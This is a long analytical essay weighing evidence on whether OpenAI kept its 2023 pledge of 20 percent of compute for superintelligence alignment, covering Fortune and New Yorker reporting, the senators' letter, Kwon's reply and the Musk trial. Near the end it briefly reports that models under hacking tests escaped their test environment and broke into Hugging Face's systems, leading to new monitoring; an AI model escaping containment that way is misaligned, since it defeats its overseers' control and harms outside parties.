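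The sources' disagreement about when the trouble began is mildly reassuring, because people who had agreed on a story, or had all absorbed the same one, would be less likely to contradict each other about something so basic. It also suggests Kahn asked about more than the headline claim and was willing to print an answer that complicated it. Still, the sources could disagree about the timing and all be mistaken about the headline claim.

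The article's greatest weakness is that it cites no internal document. Quarterly budgets must leave records, and refusals from a vice president probably do too. A spreadsheet showing the team's allocation and the company's total would have settled most of the questions that the sources couldn't. Vox published documents to support its reporting on the exit agreements, so readers could judge the evidence themselves, but for the compute story they had to trust Kahn and sources he couldn't name.

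The lack of cited documents is a reason for caution but not for disbelief, since a true story about the shortfall could easily have come out without them. An employee who leaked a budget would have risked more than one who only talked, especially at a company that had reportedly fired two members of the same team for alleged leaks a month before. A document showing OpenAI's total compute would also have been commercially sensitive.

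### What Fortune did to check the story

Kahn says he asked OpenAI, McGrew and Murati for comment and that none of them responded. They had a chance to correct the story before it appeared. Their silence doesn't confirm it, since companies ignore reporters for many reasons, and OpenAI was busy that week with Scarlett Johansson's complaint that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded strikingly like hers. Kahn cites that dispute as another case of people questioning OpenAI's public statements. It may explain why readers were ready to believe him, but it isn't evidence of how many GPUs the team received.

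The rest of Fortune's checking can only be inferred. Kahn's statement that "all the sources" confirmed the central claim suggests that he put it to each of them, and his different counts for different claims suggest that he kept track of who had said what. He also named McGrew and Murati, who could both have contradicted him publicly, which suggests some confidence in the details. Fortune's editors or lawyers may have reviewed the evidence, and Kahn may have seen messages or budgets that he had agreed not to mention. But he doesn't describe any of this, so it can't count as support for the story.

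On 30 May, in an article about AI companies competing for safety researchers, Fortune (2024) stated without qualification that OpenAI "never gave the team the resources it promised them", and credited Kahn's exclusive. The article omitted the words "sources say", which had been in the exclusive's headline, but offered no new evidence. The only sources for the claim were still the same six or so people.

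## Named witnesses and later estimates of the team's share

Two former members of the Superalignment team have discussed its compute under their own names. Leike was the first. In his posts of 17 May 2024 explaining his resignation, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and was sometimes "struggling for compute".

As the team's leader, Leike must have known roughly how much compute it had asked for and how much it got, but he didn't give a percentage or mention the pledge. A team could struggle for more compute whether it had 15 percent of OpenAI's total or 1 percent. By "the past few months" he presumably meant the winter and spring, which fits the five Kahn sources who said that access got worse after the board crisis. The phrase doesn't rule out earlier trouble, since he was writing only a few short posts.

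Aschenbrenner was more direct in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a long Dwarkesh Podcast interview released in June 2024. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why the team had broken up, Aschenbrenner mentioned the press reports about the 20 percent and said that OpenAI had used the pledge to recruit a lot of people. He then said, "There was a decision to not keep that commitment", and later, "In the end, they just didn't keep the commitment."

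Aschenbrenner was on the team from its early days until April 2024, so he was there for most of its existence. He doesn't give an amount either, and he doesn't say who made the decision, when, or how he learned of it. He described the pledge as 20 percent of compute for long-term safety research, leaving out the words "to date", so he may have been judging OpenAI against a bigger promise than the one it made.

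He also had a grievance because OpenAI had just fired him. OpenAI accused him of a leak, which by his account was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers. He said the company told him that a major reason for the firing was an earlier warning he had received for sending board members a memo about poor security. In his favour, he said he had turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because he didn't want to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which left him free to speak.

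Aschenbrenner probably knew about Fortune's article when he spoke. Patel called the departures of Sutskever and Leike "the news of last week", which suggests that they recorded the interview within days of the article's publication. That makes his statement less valuable than an unprompted one, but as a member of the team he would have known firsthand whether it had a fifth of the company's compute.

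### How small the share was

Nobody published an estimate of the team's share before 2026. Kahn had reported only that it was far below 20 percent. In April 2026, in a New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes, Farrow and Marantz reported that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said its resources were between one and two percent of the company's compute.

"The company's compute" presumably means everything OpenAI was using at the time, which was more than it had in July 2023, so the estimate can't be compared directly with the pledge. If OpenAI's compute was quadrupling every year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2024, it would have grown about 3.2 times between the announcement and the end of the team. One to two percent of the total would then have equaled 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's July 2023 compute at the start, 3 to 6 percent by the end, and 2 to 4 percent on average.

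This is far less than a constant fifth of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. Two percent of the total would equal that fifth only after OpenAI's compute had grown tenfold, which would have taken about 20 months at that rate of growth, and the team lasted ten months.

The gap is much narrower on the smallest reading of the pledge, a fixed budget spread evenly at 5 percent of the base a year. An average of 2 to 4 percent would mean that the team received somewhere between two-fifths and three-quarters of what was due. And if OpenAI had planned to supply 1 percent a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year, the team was ahead of schedule. (If the base also included chips on order, as Leike told Filan, all of these percentages would be smaller.)

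The estimate also depends on what the four people were counting. A researcher on the team told Farrow and Marantz that most of its compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". A cluster is a large group of chips connected so they can work on the same job. If a company has 50 old chips and 50 new ones that each do three times as much work, a team with two of the old chips has 2 percent of the chips but only 1 percent of the computing power. If the four were counting GPUs, the team's share of computing power was probably lower than they said.

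OpenAI had promised part of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and those chips were bound to age, so giving the team old chips did not in itself break the pledge. The complaint is more serious if OpenAI already had the newer chips the team couldn't use on order that July, because Leike's definition of the pledge also committed a fifth of those to the problem the team worked on. The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money. The company disputes this. A researcher would know from daily work which cluster the team's jobs ran on, but would have had to infer why.

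The team's percentage is harder to know than its cluster, because calculating it requires both the team's compute and the company's total. Anyone who ran the team's experiments would have known the first figure, but senior staff typically know the second and others hear it second-hand. The four people who agreed on "between one and two percent" may each have seen both figures, or they may have been repeating an estimate that had circulated within the team.

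Another reason for caution is that the hypothetical schedule one of Kahn's sources described in 2024 used the same figures, 1 and 2 percent. The match could be a coincidence. The source may also have picked those figures because they were close to what the team was getting, in which case the example supports the later estimate. Or people who had read Kahn's article may have remembered the figures two years later as a fact about their own team.

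Farrow and Marantz were at least thorough. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they told David Remnick, the New Yorker's editor, that they had talked to more than a hundred people close to Altman and had interviewed Altman himself repeatedly. Farrow said he had spent months on lurid rumours about Altman's private life, found no evidence for them and reported that in the article. This suggests the two weren't out to damage Altman, and Farrow also said he hadn't come away thinking of him as a villain.

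They didn't discuss the pledge with Remnick, so the interview doesn't explain how the four people knew the figure. For other parts of the article they had documents, including Sutskever's memos about Altman and notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 to co-found Anthropic. Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI predate the pledge. In the passage on the team's compute, Farrow and Marantz cite only people, as Kahn did.

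### Whether executives had given up on the pledge

Farrow and Marantz also report that Leike complained to Murati about the compute, and that she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

If Murati did say, as the New Yorker reports, that OpenAI could never have done what it promised, her answer hurts the company more than the percentage does. At least one senior executive would then have understood the pledge much as the team did, and have known that the company wasn't keeping it. She could have defended OpenAI well by answering that the team would get most of its compute in 2027, or that other teams were using the rest of the 20 percent to work on the same problem.

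The account has weak points. Farrow and Marantz paraphrase the exchange, and in the passage that thezvi quotes they don't say when it happened or who told them about it. The most likely source is Leike, who spoke to them on the record about other matters and had long since left for Anthropic, a competitor. Murati may have been rejecting a bigger demand than the pledge, such as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute as it grew. But Leike had carefully defined in 2023 what the 20 percent was a share of, so he is unlikely to have confused the two.

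Murati's remark doesn't fully fit with Aschenbrenner's "decision". If the pledge was never realistic, OpenAI had no need to decide to drop it. Both could still be right if the executives who ran the budget had doubted the pledge from the start, and if nobody left after November 2023 had enough influence to make them honour it.

Aschenbrenner gave Patel a second explanation. He said OpenAI had made the commitment because people there recognised that something, such as a new product, would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research. In practice, he said, "There was always something more urgent". OpenAI set its compute budget every quarter, so a launch or a big training run could have taken priority over the team each time without anyone deciding to abandon the pledge.

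The board crisis may have made this worse. Aschenbrenner said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had refused to sign the employees' letter demanding Altman's return, and that Leike was one of the two most senior people who hadn't signed it. Since Sutskever had voted to fire Altman, both leaders of the team had reason to expect a cool reception afterwards. Aschenbrenner also said that before he was fired, a company lawyer asked him whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to OpenAI. If so, someone in management distrusted the team by April 2024. That might have made executives less willing to give the team scarce GPUs, but neither Aschenbrenner nor Kahn's sources said the refusals were a punishment.

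Whether OpenAI meant the pledge when it made it is a separate question. Farrow and Marantz describe Altman as wavering in the spring of 2023, when he stopped talking about endowing a prize and began to argue for an in-house team. Leike told them, "It was a pretty effective retention tool." thezvi puts these passages under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake", which goes further than Leike did, because a promise that persuades people to stay can still be sincere.

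Leike's remark that the initiative helped OpenAI keep researchers supports Aschenbrenner's statement that the compute pledge helped it hire them. Some of these researchers could probably have worked elsewhere, so the announcement benefited OpenAI whether or not the team ever received the GPUs.

### What emerged in Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026, was the best chance of getting documents or sworn testimony about the pledge. The available court reports, deposition excerpts and exhibits contain nothing about the 20 percent. Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the charity Musk had helped to fund. The lawyers had years of internal messages to draw on, and Sutskever, Altman and many others testified.

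Sutskever might have been the most useful witness on the subject. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains excerpts from his sworn testimony in October 2025, most of it about a 52-page memo he had sent to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023 to make the case against Altman. The parts of the memo the lawyers discussed concern Altman's alleged lying, his treatment of other executives and the safety review of one model. Sutskever was leading the Superalignment team when he wrote it, so a large shortfall in the team's compute would have been an obvious complaint. But the lawyers discussed only some of the memo, and he may not have expected the team to be using much compute so early.

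When Musk's lawyer asked him why he had left, Sutskever said he had "a big new vision" that was better suited to a new company. He didn't mention compute, and nobody asked him about it in the published excerpts. He also testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had little reason to volunteer criticism of it. In court the following May, he called the team's work the most important at OpenAI "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). His opinion of the research doesn't show how many GPUs the team received.

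The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, another of OpenAI's safety teams, described the company becoming less focused on research and more on commercial products during her time there. On cross-examination, she was asked whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." The question seems to have been about why OpenAI needed Microsoft's money, and it did not concern how the company divided its GPUs.

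According to the same report, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to disband both her team and the Superalignment team. The date is wrong for Superalignment, which had ended in May, as WIRED's trial report also says. Either Campbell or the reporter probably conflated the two closures.

OpenAI's side called Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who chairs its safety and security committee. He testified that about 200 people at the company worked on safety and that, in his experience, it had not put profit first, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Lopatto and Field (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reported that he said other teams were doing some of the research of the disbanded Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, three months after Superalignment ended, so he could not have seen its budget first-hand as a director.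 The number of safety staff also doesn't show how much compute they have.

Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, hosts a catalogue of the trial exhibits. Its preview describes 27 defence exhibits, and none of the descriptions mentions the pledge. The 27 include text messages, tweets, a letter of intent to buy OpenAI's assets and hundreds of pages of rules for charitable funds. They also include a 56-paragraph statement of facts that both sides accepted, covering OpenAI's corporate history, Musk's donations and Microsoft's investments. These are only part of the trial record, and a complaint about safety spending would more likely appear in Musk's exhibits.

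The silence is easy to explain, because Musk's case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had misused a charity for private gain, and he had left the company five years before the pledge. His lawyers could have used the pledge as an example of misplaced priorities, but they didn't need it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also seems to have restricted talk of AI catastrophe, which would have made the Superalignment team's purpose awkward to explain to a jury. Drew's *Doom Ban, Meme Coins and 7 More Highlights from Musk v. OpenAI* lists a "doom ban" among the memorable moments of the trial's first week.

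On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but KTVU reported that the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, and that Musk planned to appeal. Because the case was decided on timing, the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had neglected safety. OpenAI's victory is therefore no evidence that it supplied the compute.

### How many separate witnesses there are

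Everyone known to have spoken about the shortfall either worked on the Superalignment team or knew it well. Fortune had about six sources, TechCrunch had one and the New Yorker had four. Adding Leike and Aschenbrenner makes about 13 people, or fewer if anyone was counted twice.

Kahn's six sources and the New Yorker's four probably overlap. If Kahn had picked his six at random from a group of 25 people, and Farrow and Marantz had picked their four from the same group, there would be about a 70 percent chance that at least one person was in both. With a group of 50, to allow for colleagues on other teams, the chance would be about 40 percent. The real chance is probably higher, because someone who has talked to one reporter is more likely than average to talk to another. Leike, who spoke to the New Yorker by name, could also have been one of its four.

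Aschenbrenner, at least, was probably not one of Fortune's six sources. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or vested equity, and by then Aschenbrenner had neither, because OpenAI had fired him just before his equity began to vest. If he was the only witness outside the six, there were seven in total. So there were probably between seven and 13 separate witnesses, which is a lot for a team of about 25.

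More witnesses would add less if they were all passing on the same information, which can easily happen. Under questioning, Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo had come from Murati, though they looked like evidence from across the company. He said he had believed what she told him without checking it with the other people involved. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this."

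The accounts of the team's compute are better founded than that, at least on the basic point that GPUs were short. Leike ran the team and Aschenbrenner worked on it, so both could know this firsthand. The exact share is less certain, because all the estimates could come from one person who had seen the company's total. An account from someone outside the team who handled the budget would help most. Murati is the closest to such a witness, but her remark to Leike is public only in the New Yorker's paraphrase.

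## How OpenAI answered

OpenAI's first responses to the break-up of the Superalignment team didn't mention compute. On 17 May 2024, it told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. This addressed the suspicion that the company was abandoning the work by presenting the change as a move rather than a closure. Holmes writes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that critics took the explanation as a further sign that OpenAI wasn't serious about safety.

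The reorganisation made the pledge harder to check. While the team existed, someone with access to the budget could compare the team's GPUs with a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Once the researchers worked in several groups alongside colleagues with other goals, OpenAI would have had to classify individual computing jobs to know how much compute was going to aligning superintelligence.

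Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X within days of his resignation. Leike had complained about compute and written that "safety culture and processes" had taken second place to "shiny products". Kahn quotes them as saying they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They answered the accusation about culture in general terms but, in the parts Kahn quotes, did not address the complaint about compute.

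Their reply bears indirectly on the pledge. They called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI planned to put far more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI had treated safety work on its current models as separate from the new effort. If the company moved GPUs from long-term research to testing, its total spending on safety might not fall, but less of it would go to the problem it had promised the compute for.

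OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune, so Kahn's article of 21 May contains no denial. The company's first known answer about the 20 percent pledge came ten weeks later, after five senators had asked about it.

### The senators' question

On 22 July 2024, U.S. Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote to Altman. They asked twelve questions on subjects including cybersecurity, whistleblowing and the exit agreements, and requested answers by 13 August. The Decoder described their letter as a response to press reports, some of which relied on former employees.

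The lawmakers first asked whether OpenAI intended to keep its promise and devote a fifth of its computing resources to "research on AI safety." If so, they wanted to know what steps it had taken or would take, and if not, what percentage safety research was getting. In a footnote to the words "20 percent" they cited OpenAI's announcement and Kahn's article, so their formal question was based partly on what Kahn's anonymous sources had told him.

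The senators worded their question loosely. They left out "to date", so they seemed to be asking about a fifth of everything OpenAI had. They also referred to research on AI safety, which is a much wider category than the alignment of superintelligence. OpenAI later described the pledge as covering safety in general, a description the senators had already accepted.

The questions also made it easy for the company to avoid giving a number, because it had to provide the actual percentage only if it answered no. If it answered yes, it only had to describe its steps. A refusal would have been much more conspicuous if the questions had called for the percentage in either case, along with the date of the compute total used to calculate it.

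### What OpenAI told them

OpenAI replied around the start of August, almost two weeks before the deadline. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers’ concerns*, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered for the company. Kwon wrote that in July 2023 OpenAI had promised AI safety "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", to be supplied over several years. He said the company had always intended this to go to safety work throughout OpenAI, "not just to a specific team", and added, "We continue to uphold this commitment."

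In his answer on the pledge, Kwon didn't say how much compute OpenAI had allocated, whether as a number of GPUs, a sum of money or a percentage. He also didn't name any team that had received some of it or describe the steps the senators had asked about. "Uphold" could mean that OpenAI had been supplying a fifth of its 2023 compute all along, or that it still intended to supply the total by July 2027.

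Kwon also did not deny the shortfall. Kahn's sources had said that the team never got anything close to 20 percent and that executives routinely turned down its requests for more. Nothing in Kwon's answer contradicted either claim. He disputed the conclusion that OpenAI had therefore broken its promise, since on his account the team was only one of the groups entitled to the compute.

Altman made the same argument on X at about the same time. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that, "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company". He also announced that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next major model.

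The pledge changed a little each time someone restated it, as the table shows.

| Version | Share | Of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | The next four years |
| The senators' question, July 2024 | 20% | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| Kwon's reply, about 1 August 2024 | At least 20% | Computing resources "we had secured" | AI safety across the company | "Multi-year" |
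| Altman's post, about 1 August 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

OpenAI added "at least" to the pledge, which made it sound slightly more generous, but made the rest vaguer. Kwon replaced the four-year term with a period that had no end date. He used the words "had secured", which implied that the 20 percent applied only to compute secured by a certain date, but a senator who didn't know about the July 2023 cut-off would probably have missed this. Altman didn't specify which compute the 20 percent was measured against.

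Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch criticized the reply a few days later and thought this was a serious fault. He said most people confused a fifth of OpenAI's compute with a fifth of what it had in July 2023, to be used over four years. The senators had just made the same mistake in their question, and Stein-Perlman called Kwon's wording "close to the maximally misleading way" of stating the narrower promise. He thought a company is "kinda culpable" if it publishes a confusing announcement, sees that people have misunderstood it and doesn't correct them.

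The press coverage supports his account. LatestLY reported that OpenAI was committing at least 20 percent of its computing resources, without mentioning 2023. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* also got the share wrong, reporting that the company would allocate "up to 20%". Altman had stated a minimum, whereas a company could meet an "up to 20%" pledge by supplying 1 percent.

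Kwon's answer to another question suggests that the vagueness may not have been deliberate. The senators asked whether OpenAI would remove any other contract terms that could punish former employees for speaking out, such as terms barring them from tender offers, where they could sell their shares. OpenAI repeated that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, which answered an older accusation. Stein-Perlman found this reply puzzling, because he thought OpenAI had little reason to exclude people from the sales and would have gained by clearly saying it wouldn't. Whoever drafted the letter may have been reusing approved language, and the passage on compute may have been unclear for the same reason.

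### Who the compute was for

Kwon was right that OpenAI hadn't promised the compute to one team alone. The announcement and Leike's interviews had both described it as compute for the alignment problem a year before the scandal, so OpenAI can't have invented this explanation in 2024 as an excuse.

But he went much further by extending the pledge to AI safety in general, including the product safety work that the announcement had treated as separate. A group elsewhere in the company that was scaling up one of Leike's methods would have had a good claim to some of the 20 percent, but it's hard to see how a group that blocked abusive ChatGPT accounts would have.

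Kwon's statement about what the company had "always intended" is hard to disprove, because executives might privately have meant something broader than they published. But the evidence from 2023 doesn't suggest that they did, and Leike's interviews are evidence against it. Altman's claim is easier to check because it was about what OpenAI had said the previous July. That month's announcement contains no promise of compute for safety efforts across the entire company.

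The broad reading also fits badly with Murati's reported remark to Leike that the commitment had never been realistic. If ordinary safety work counted toward the pledge, OpenAI should have found it fairly easy to keep, and easier every year.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 deliver 100 units of compute a year, and it owes 20 of them annually. A year later the company has 400 units a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate that its computing power quadrupled in 2024. It spends 4 units on aligning superintelligence and 30 on all its other safety work, such as testing new models before release, training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests and watching for abuse. OpenAI has exceeded the pledge on Kwon's reading, which counts all 34 units, but has supplied only a fifth of what it owed under the 2023 wording, which counts only the 4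 spent on superintelligence. All its safety work together uses only 8.5 percent of its compute.

A growing company has to do more product safety work because it has more users and more models to test. The promised amount of compute stayed fixed at the 2023 level, so this work could eventually use more than that without OpenAI giving any extra GPUs to the problem the pledge was about. Nobody outside the company knows whether this had happened by August 2024. If it had, that could explain how Kwon could write that OpenAI was upholding the commitment while the people who had worked on Superalignment said they had received so little.

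Kwon insisted that the pledge had always applied across the company, which he had no reason to add unless he knew that people understood it differently. His use of the word "safety" has a more innocent explanation. The senators had asked about "research on AI safety", and a policy executive might have repeated their term without meaning to redefine anything, since many people outside the field treat alignment and safety as the same thing.

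### Stein-Perlman's criticism and his clarification

Stein-Perlman at first took OpenAI to be denying that it had ever committed compute to Superalignment, and he called this "straightforward gaslighting". He based his reading of the pledge on the "this effort" sentence in the summary of the 2023 announcement. As far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI and close to it, had understood the compute to be for Superalignment, and he had never heard anyone suggest that the pledge covered other work. He admitted that he hadn't found a fully explicit statement from the company that the compute was for Superalignment.

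After quoting the longer sentence from further down the announcement, he later added a clarification that the commitment was compute for superintelligence alignment, not for the Superalignment team. This conceded part of Kwon's argument. He still excluded the work of three other groups, at least on nearer-term problems: the post-training team, which turns a raw model into a usable product; the safety systems team; and the preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

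Stein-Perlman's clarification is a better reading of the pledge than his original one, and it leaves a narrower complaint that is harder to answer. He accepted that the literal pledge might not require OpenAI to give safety any compute until 2027, but argued that the company had violated the pledge's spirit by refusing the team compute and not giving it a plan for when the compute would come. Kwon could have answered this without revealing any commercially sensitive total, for instance by telling the senators that OpenAI had a schedule, or that a named group had taken over the research and its GPUs.

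Stein-Perlman also denied that the team went short because other safety work needed the compute. If he is right, OpenAI loses its most sympathetic defence, that it had to choose between two kinds of safety research. But he gave no source, and someone outside the company could hardly have known how OpenAI used every GPU it refused the team. Kahn's sources did not address this in his article.

Stein-Perlman thought the pledge was less important than the senators' questions about penalties for former employees, whether staff had raised cybersecurity concerns, and giving government agencies access to the next model for testing.

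### The Community Note on Altman's post

Some X users disputed Altman's post. On X's Community Notes feature, volunteers propose corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. The public sees a note only if enough raters find it helpful, including raters who have tended to disagree with each other in the past.

The proposed note on Altman's post said that the original 20 percent was for "the superalignment effort co-led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike", not for safety efforts across the company. It added that the team "never received the promised compute", and linked to OpenAI's announcement and Kahn's article. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) records that a volunteer had rated the note helpful by 07:55 UTC on 1 August. This was just before 1 a.m. in San Francisco, so Altman had probably posted the previous evening.

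Other volunteers also rated the note helpful. Birdwatch Archive preserves one rating from later that morning, in which the volunteer credited the note with good sources and important context, and another from 2 August. But three favourable ratings don't establish that X ever showed the note to the public. Confirming that would require the note's final status or a copy of the post with the note underneath, so it is safest to call it a proposed note.

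Altman's post had described the pledge too broadly. The note fairly corrected him on the main point and included "secured to date", which he had left out. The note's sentence about the team is weaker because it describes the compute as promised to the team, which is slightly too narrow and is the reading that Stein-Perlman gave up. It also states as fact what Kahn had reported from unnamed sources.

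### What OpenAI disputed in 2026

OpenAI had another chance to answer in April 2026, when the New Yorker published a much more specific account of the shortfall. In the passage that thezvi quotes, Farrow and Marantz report the estimate of 1 to 2 percent, the old cluster, the researchers' belief that OpenAI was reserving better hardware for profitable work, and Murati's remark. They include one denial, "OpenAI disputes this", right after the sentence about profitable work.

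OpenAI appears to have denied keeping the better chips for work that made money. That denial is about motive or policy, and it could be true even if the team had only old hardware. For example, managers might have assigned clusters by job size, which would have left a small research team with the older chips whatever its subject.

The passage includes no denial of the 1 to 2 percent figure, but that doesn't amount to an admission. Magazines don't print everything a company tells them, and OpenAI may have objected to the figure in a conversation that Farrow and Marantz summarised in three words. Still, they seem to have been willing to print detailed objections. In their account of a disputed board vote from OpenAI's early years, they report that the company told them several employees shared its recollection of the vote, and that it supplied the minutes as support. Their passage on compute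 mentions no similar records from OpenAI about the team's GPUs.

Altman also spoke about safety more broadly. According to Tech Brew, he said that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". He was describing his outlook and did not commit OpenAI to any amount of compute. His remarks suggest that by 2026 he felt little need to defend the pledge in the terms OpenAI had used to make it.

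OpenAI may still use those terms in some places. The tracking site ConductAtlas, in an entry headed *Superalignment Research Commitment*, summarises an OpenAI safety document as stating that the company has dedicated a team and 20 percent of its computing resources to keeping far more capable systems aligned. This is close to the reading that Kwon rejected. But ConductAtlas rates its own analysis as only medium confidence and may have been summarising text left over from 2023, so the entry is poor evidence of what OpenAI says now.

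As of December 2026, OpenAI has apparently never published how much of its compute has gone to aligning superintelligence or to safety as a whole. When OpenAI's side defended its record in the Musk trial, the figure it gave was Kolter's count of about 200 people working on safety.

In August 2026, OpenAI published a 20 percent figure that measures something different from the pledge. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new system for monitoring OpenAI's riskiest work was adding about a fifth to the compute used by the work it covered. If that work used a quarter of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring would need extra compute equal to 5 percent of the total. Comparing the figure with the pledge would require knowing how much work the system covered and converting the result into a share of the 2023 base.

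OpenAI introduced the monitoring after models it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Time, 2026) described the company as shifting resources towards safety. All of this would count towards the pledge as Kwon defined it. Whether it would count under the 2023 wording is less clear. Monitoring is the sort of safety work on existing models that OpenAI had listed separately. But a system that has to contain models capable of breaking out also begins to address the problem the Superalignment team was set up to solve.

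## Whether the pledge was broken

Kahn reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI decided not to keep it, and thezvi said that it was fake from the start. OpenAI said that it is keeping the pledge. The critics' three charges need different evidence, as does a fourth, that OpenAI changed the terms afterwards.

| Verdict | Meaning | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
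| Unfulfilled so far | OpenAI hasn't yet supplied the promised compute but still could | The compute it has spent on aligning superintelligence, set against a fifth of the July 2023 base |
| Broken | OpenAI failed to supply compute when it was due, or gave up on supplying it | A schedule that it missed, or a decision to drop the pledge |
| Redefined | OpenAI changed the terms later and judged itself by the new ones | The wording of 2023 next to the wording of 2024 |
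| Never meant seriously | The people who approved the pledge didn't intend to keep it | What they wrote, budgeted or said in private around July 2023 |

More than one of these can be true. A company might redefine a promise because it has broken it, and people often break promises they sincerely made. A promise can also be broken before its deadline, as when a borrower with four years to repay a loan tells the lender in the first year that he has given up on repaying it.

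The conclusion that OpenAI redefined the pledge is the easiest to support, because all the evidence is public. In 2023 OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, and in 2024 Kwon and Altman described it as compute for safety work across the company. NDTV then reported the new version as if it were the original, writing that OpenAI would "continue to uphold" a promise of 20 percent of its computing resources for safety-related research. It is less clear that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, since the senators had used the broader term first.

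### The argument for "broken"

The argument that OpenAI broke the pledge has four premises:

1. OpenAI made a definite public promise.
2. The Superalignment team was its main intended recipient.
3. The team got far less than any reasonable schedule implied.
4. Disbanding the team ended the prospect of catching up.

OpenAI's pledge specified a share, a base, a purpose and a term. The company warned that the research goal was "not guaranteed to succeed" but put no such condition on the compute. Leike told Wiblin that the pledge showed the company was serious, because "Nobody forced them to" make it. Kwon also called it a commitment when he answered the senators, so OpenAI can't now treat it as a loose statement of intent. Someone defending OpenAI could still say that the promise was too vague to break, because it had no unit or schedule and nobody reading the announcement could have worked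 out how many GPUs the company owed by a given date. Because of this vagueness, a breach is only clear if OpenAI fell short on every fair reading.

The premise that the compute was promised to the team is weaker, because Leike had said in 2023 that it was for the problem and not necessarily for his team. The argument doesn't need this premise, because the compute was for aligning superintelligence and the team was doing most of that work at the time. Without the premise, though, the argument depends on how much compute other teams were using for the same problem, which only OpenAI knows.

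### What one to two percent proves

The New Yorker estimated that the team got one to two percent of OpenAI's compute. If the company's compute had stayed at 100 units a year, as in the earlier example, the team would have received 1 to 2 units a year. This is far below 20 units and also below 5, so it is enough only for the late schedule, which starts at 1 unit.

OpenAI's compute was growing, so a constant share of it amounted to more each month. The table shows how much of the compute due to the team over its ten months it would have received, first with no growth and then with OpenAI's compute quadrupling every year.

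| Schedule | Units due in ten months | Received, no growth | Received, fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, all four years | 16.7 | 5–10% | 9–19% |
| A budget of 20 units, spread evenly | 4.2 | 20–40% | 38–75% |
| A budget of 20 units, mostly at the end | 0.8 | 100–200% | 190–380% |

The estimate proves a breach only if the late schedule is unreasonable, but that schedule fits Leike's plan, which put the heaviest use of compute near the end.

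OpenAI's wording counts against this reading, because "We are dedicating" is an odd phrase for compute that would mostly arrive in three years. Leike had also called the pledge much more than a threefold increase on earlier alignment spending. With 1 unit a year, that would have been true of the early years only if alignment had previously received less than a third of a unit. He may have been thinking of the four-year total, so this isn't decisive.

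A bigger difficulty is that nobody told the team about any schedule, according to one of Kahn's sources. If managers had been saving the compute for 2026 and 2027, they had good reason to tell the researchers, who could then have planned their experiments around it and would have had less cause to complain.

### What the refusals and Murati's remark add

The percentage alone doesn't rule out that the team had little to run. The refused requests make that unlikely, because a team that repeatedly asks for GPUs wants more than it has, at least for some experiments. If the pledge was a reserve for researchers to draw on when they had a good use for it, refusing sound requests broke it, whatever the schedule. But Kahn doesn't describe the requests, so we can't tell how many were sound, and a manager working to a late schedule might have refused even good ones.

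Murati's reported remark to Leike that the commitment had never been realistic is more direct evidence. If she told him to stop pressing for the compute for that reason, she no longer treated the pledge as something OpenAI had to fulfill, either then or in the fourth year. Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI decided not to keep the pledge supports the same conclusion.

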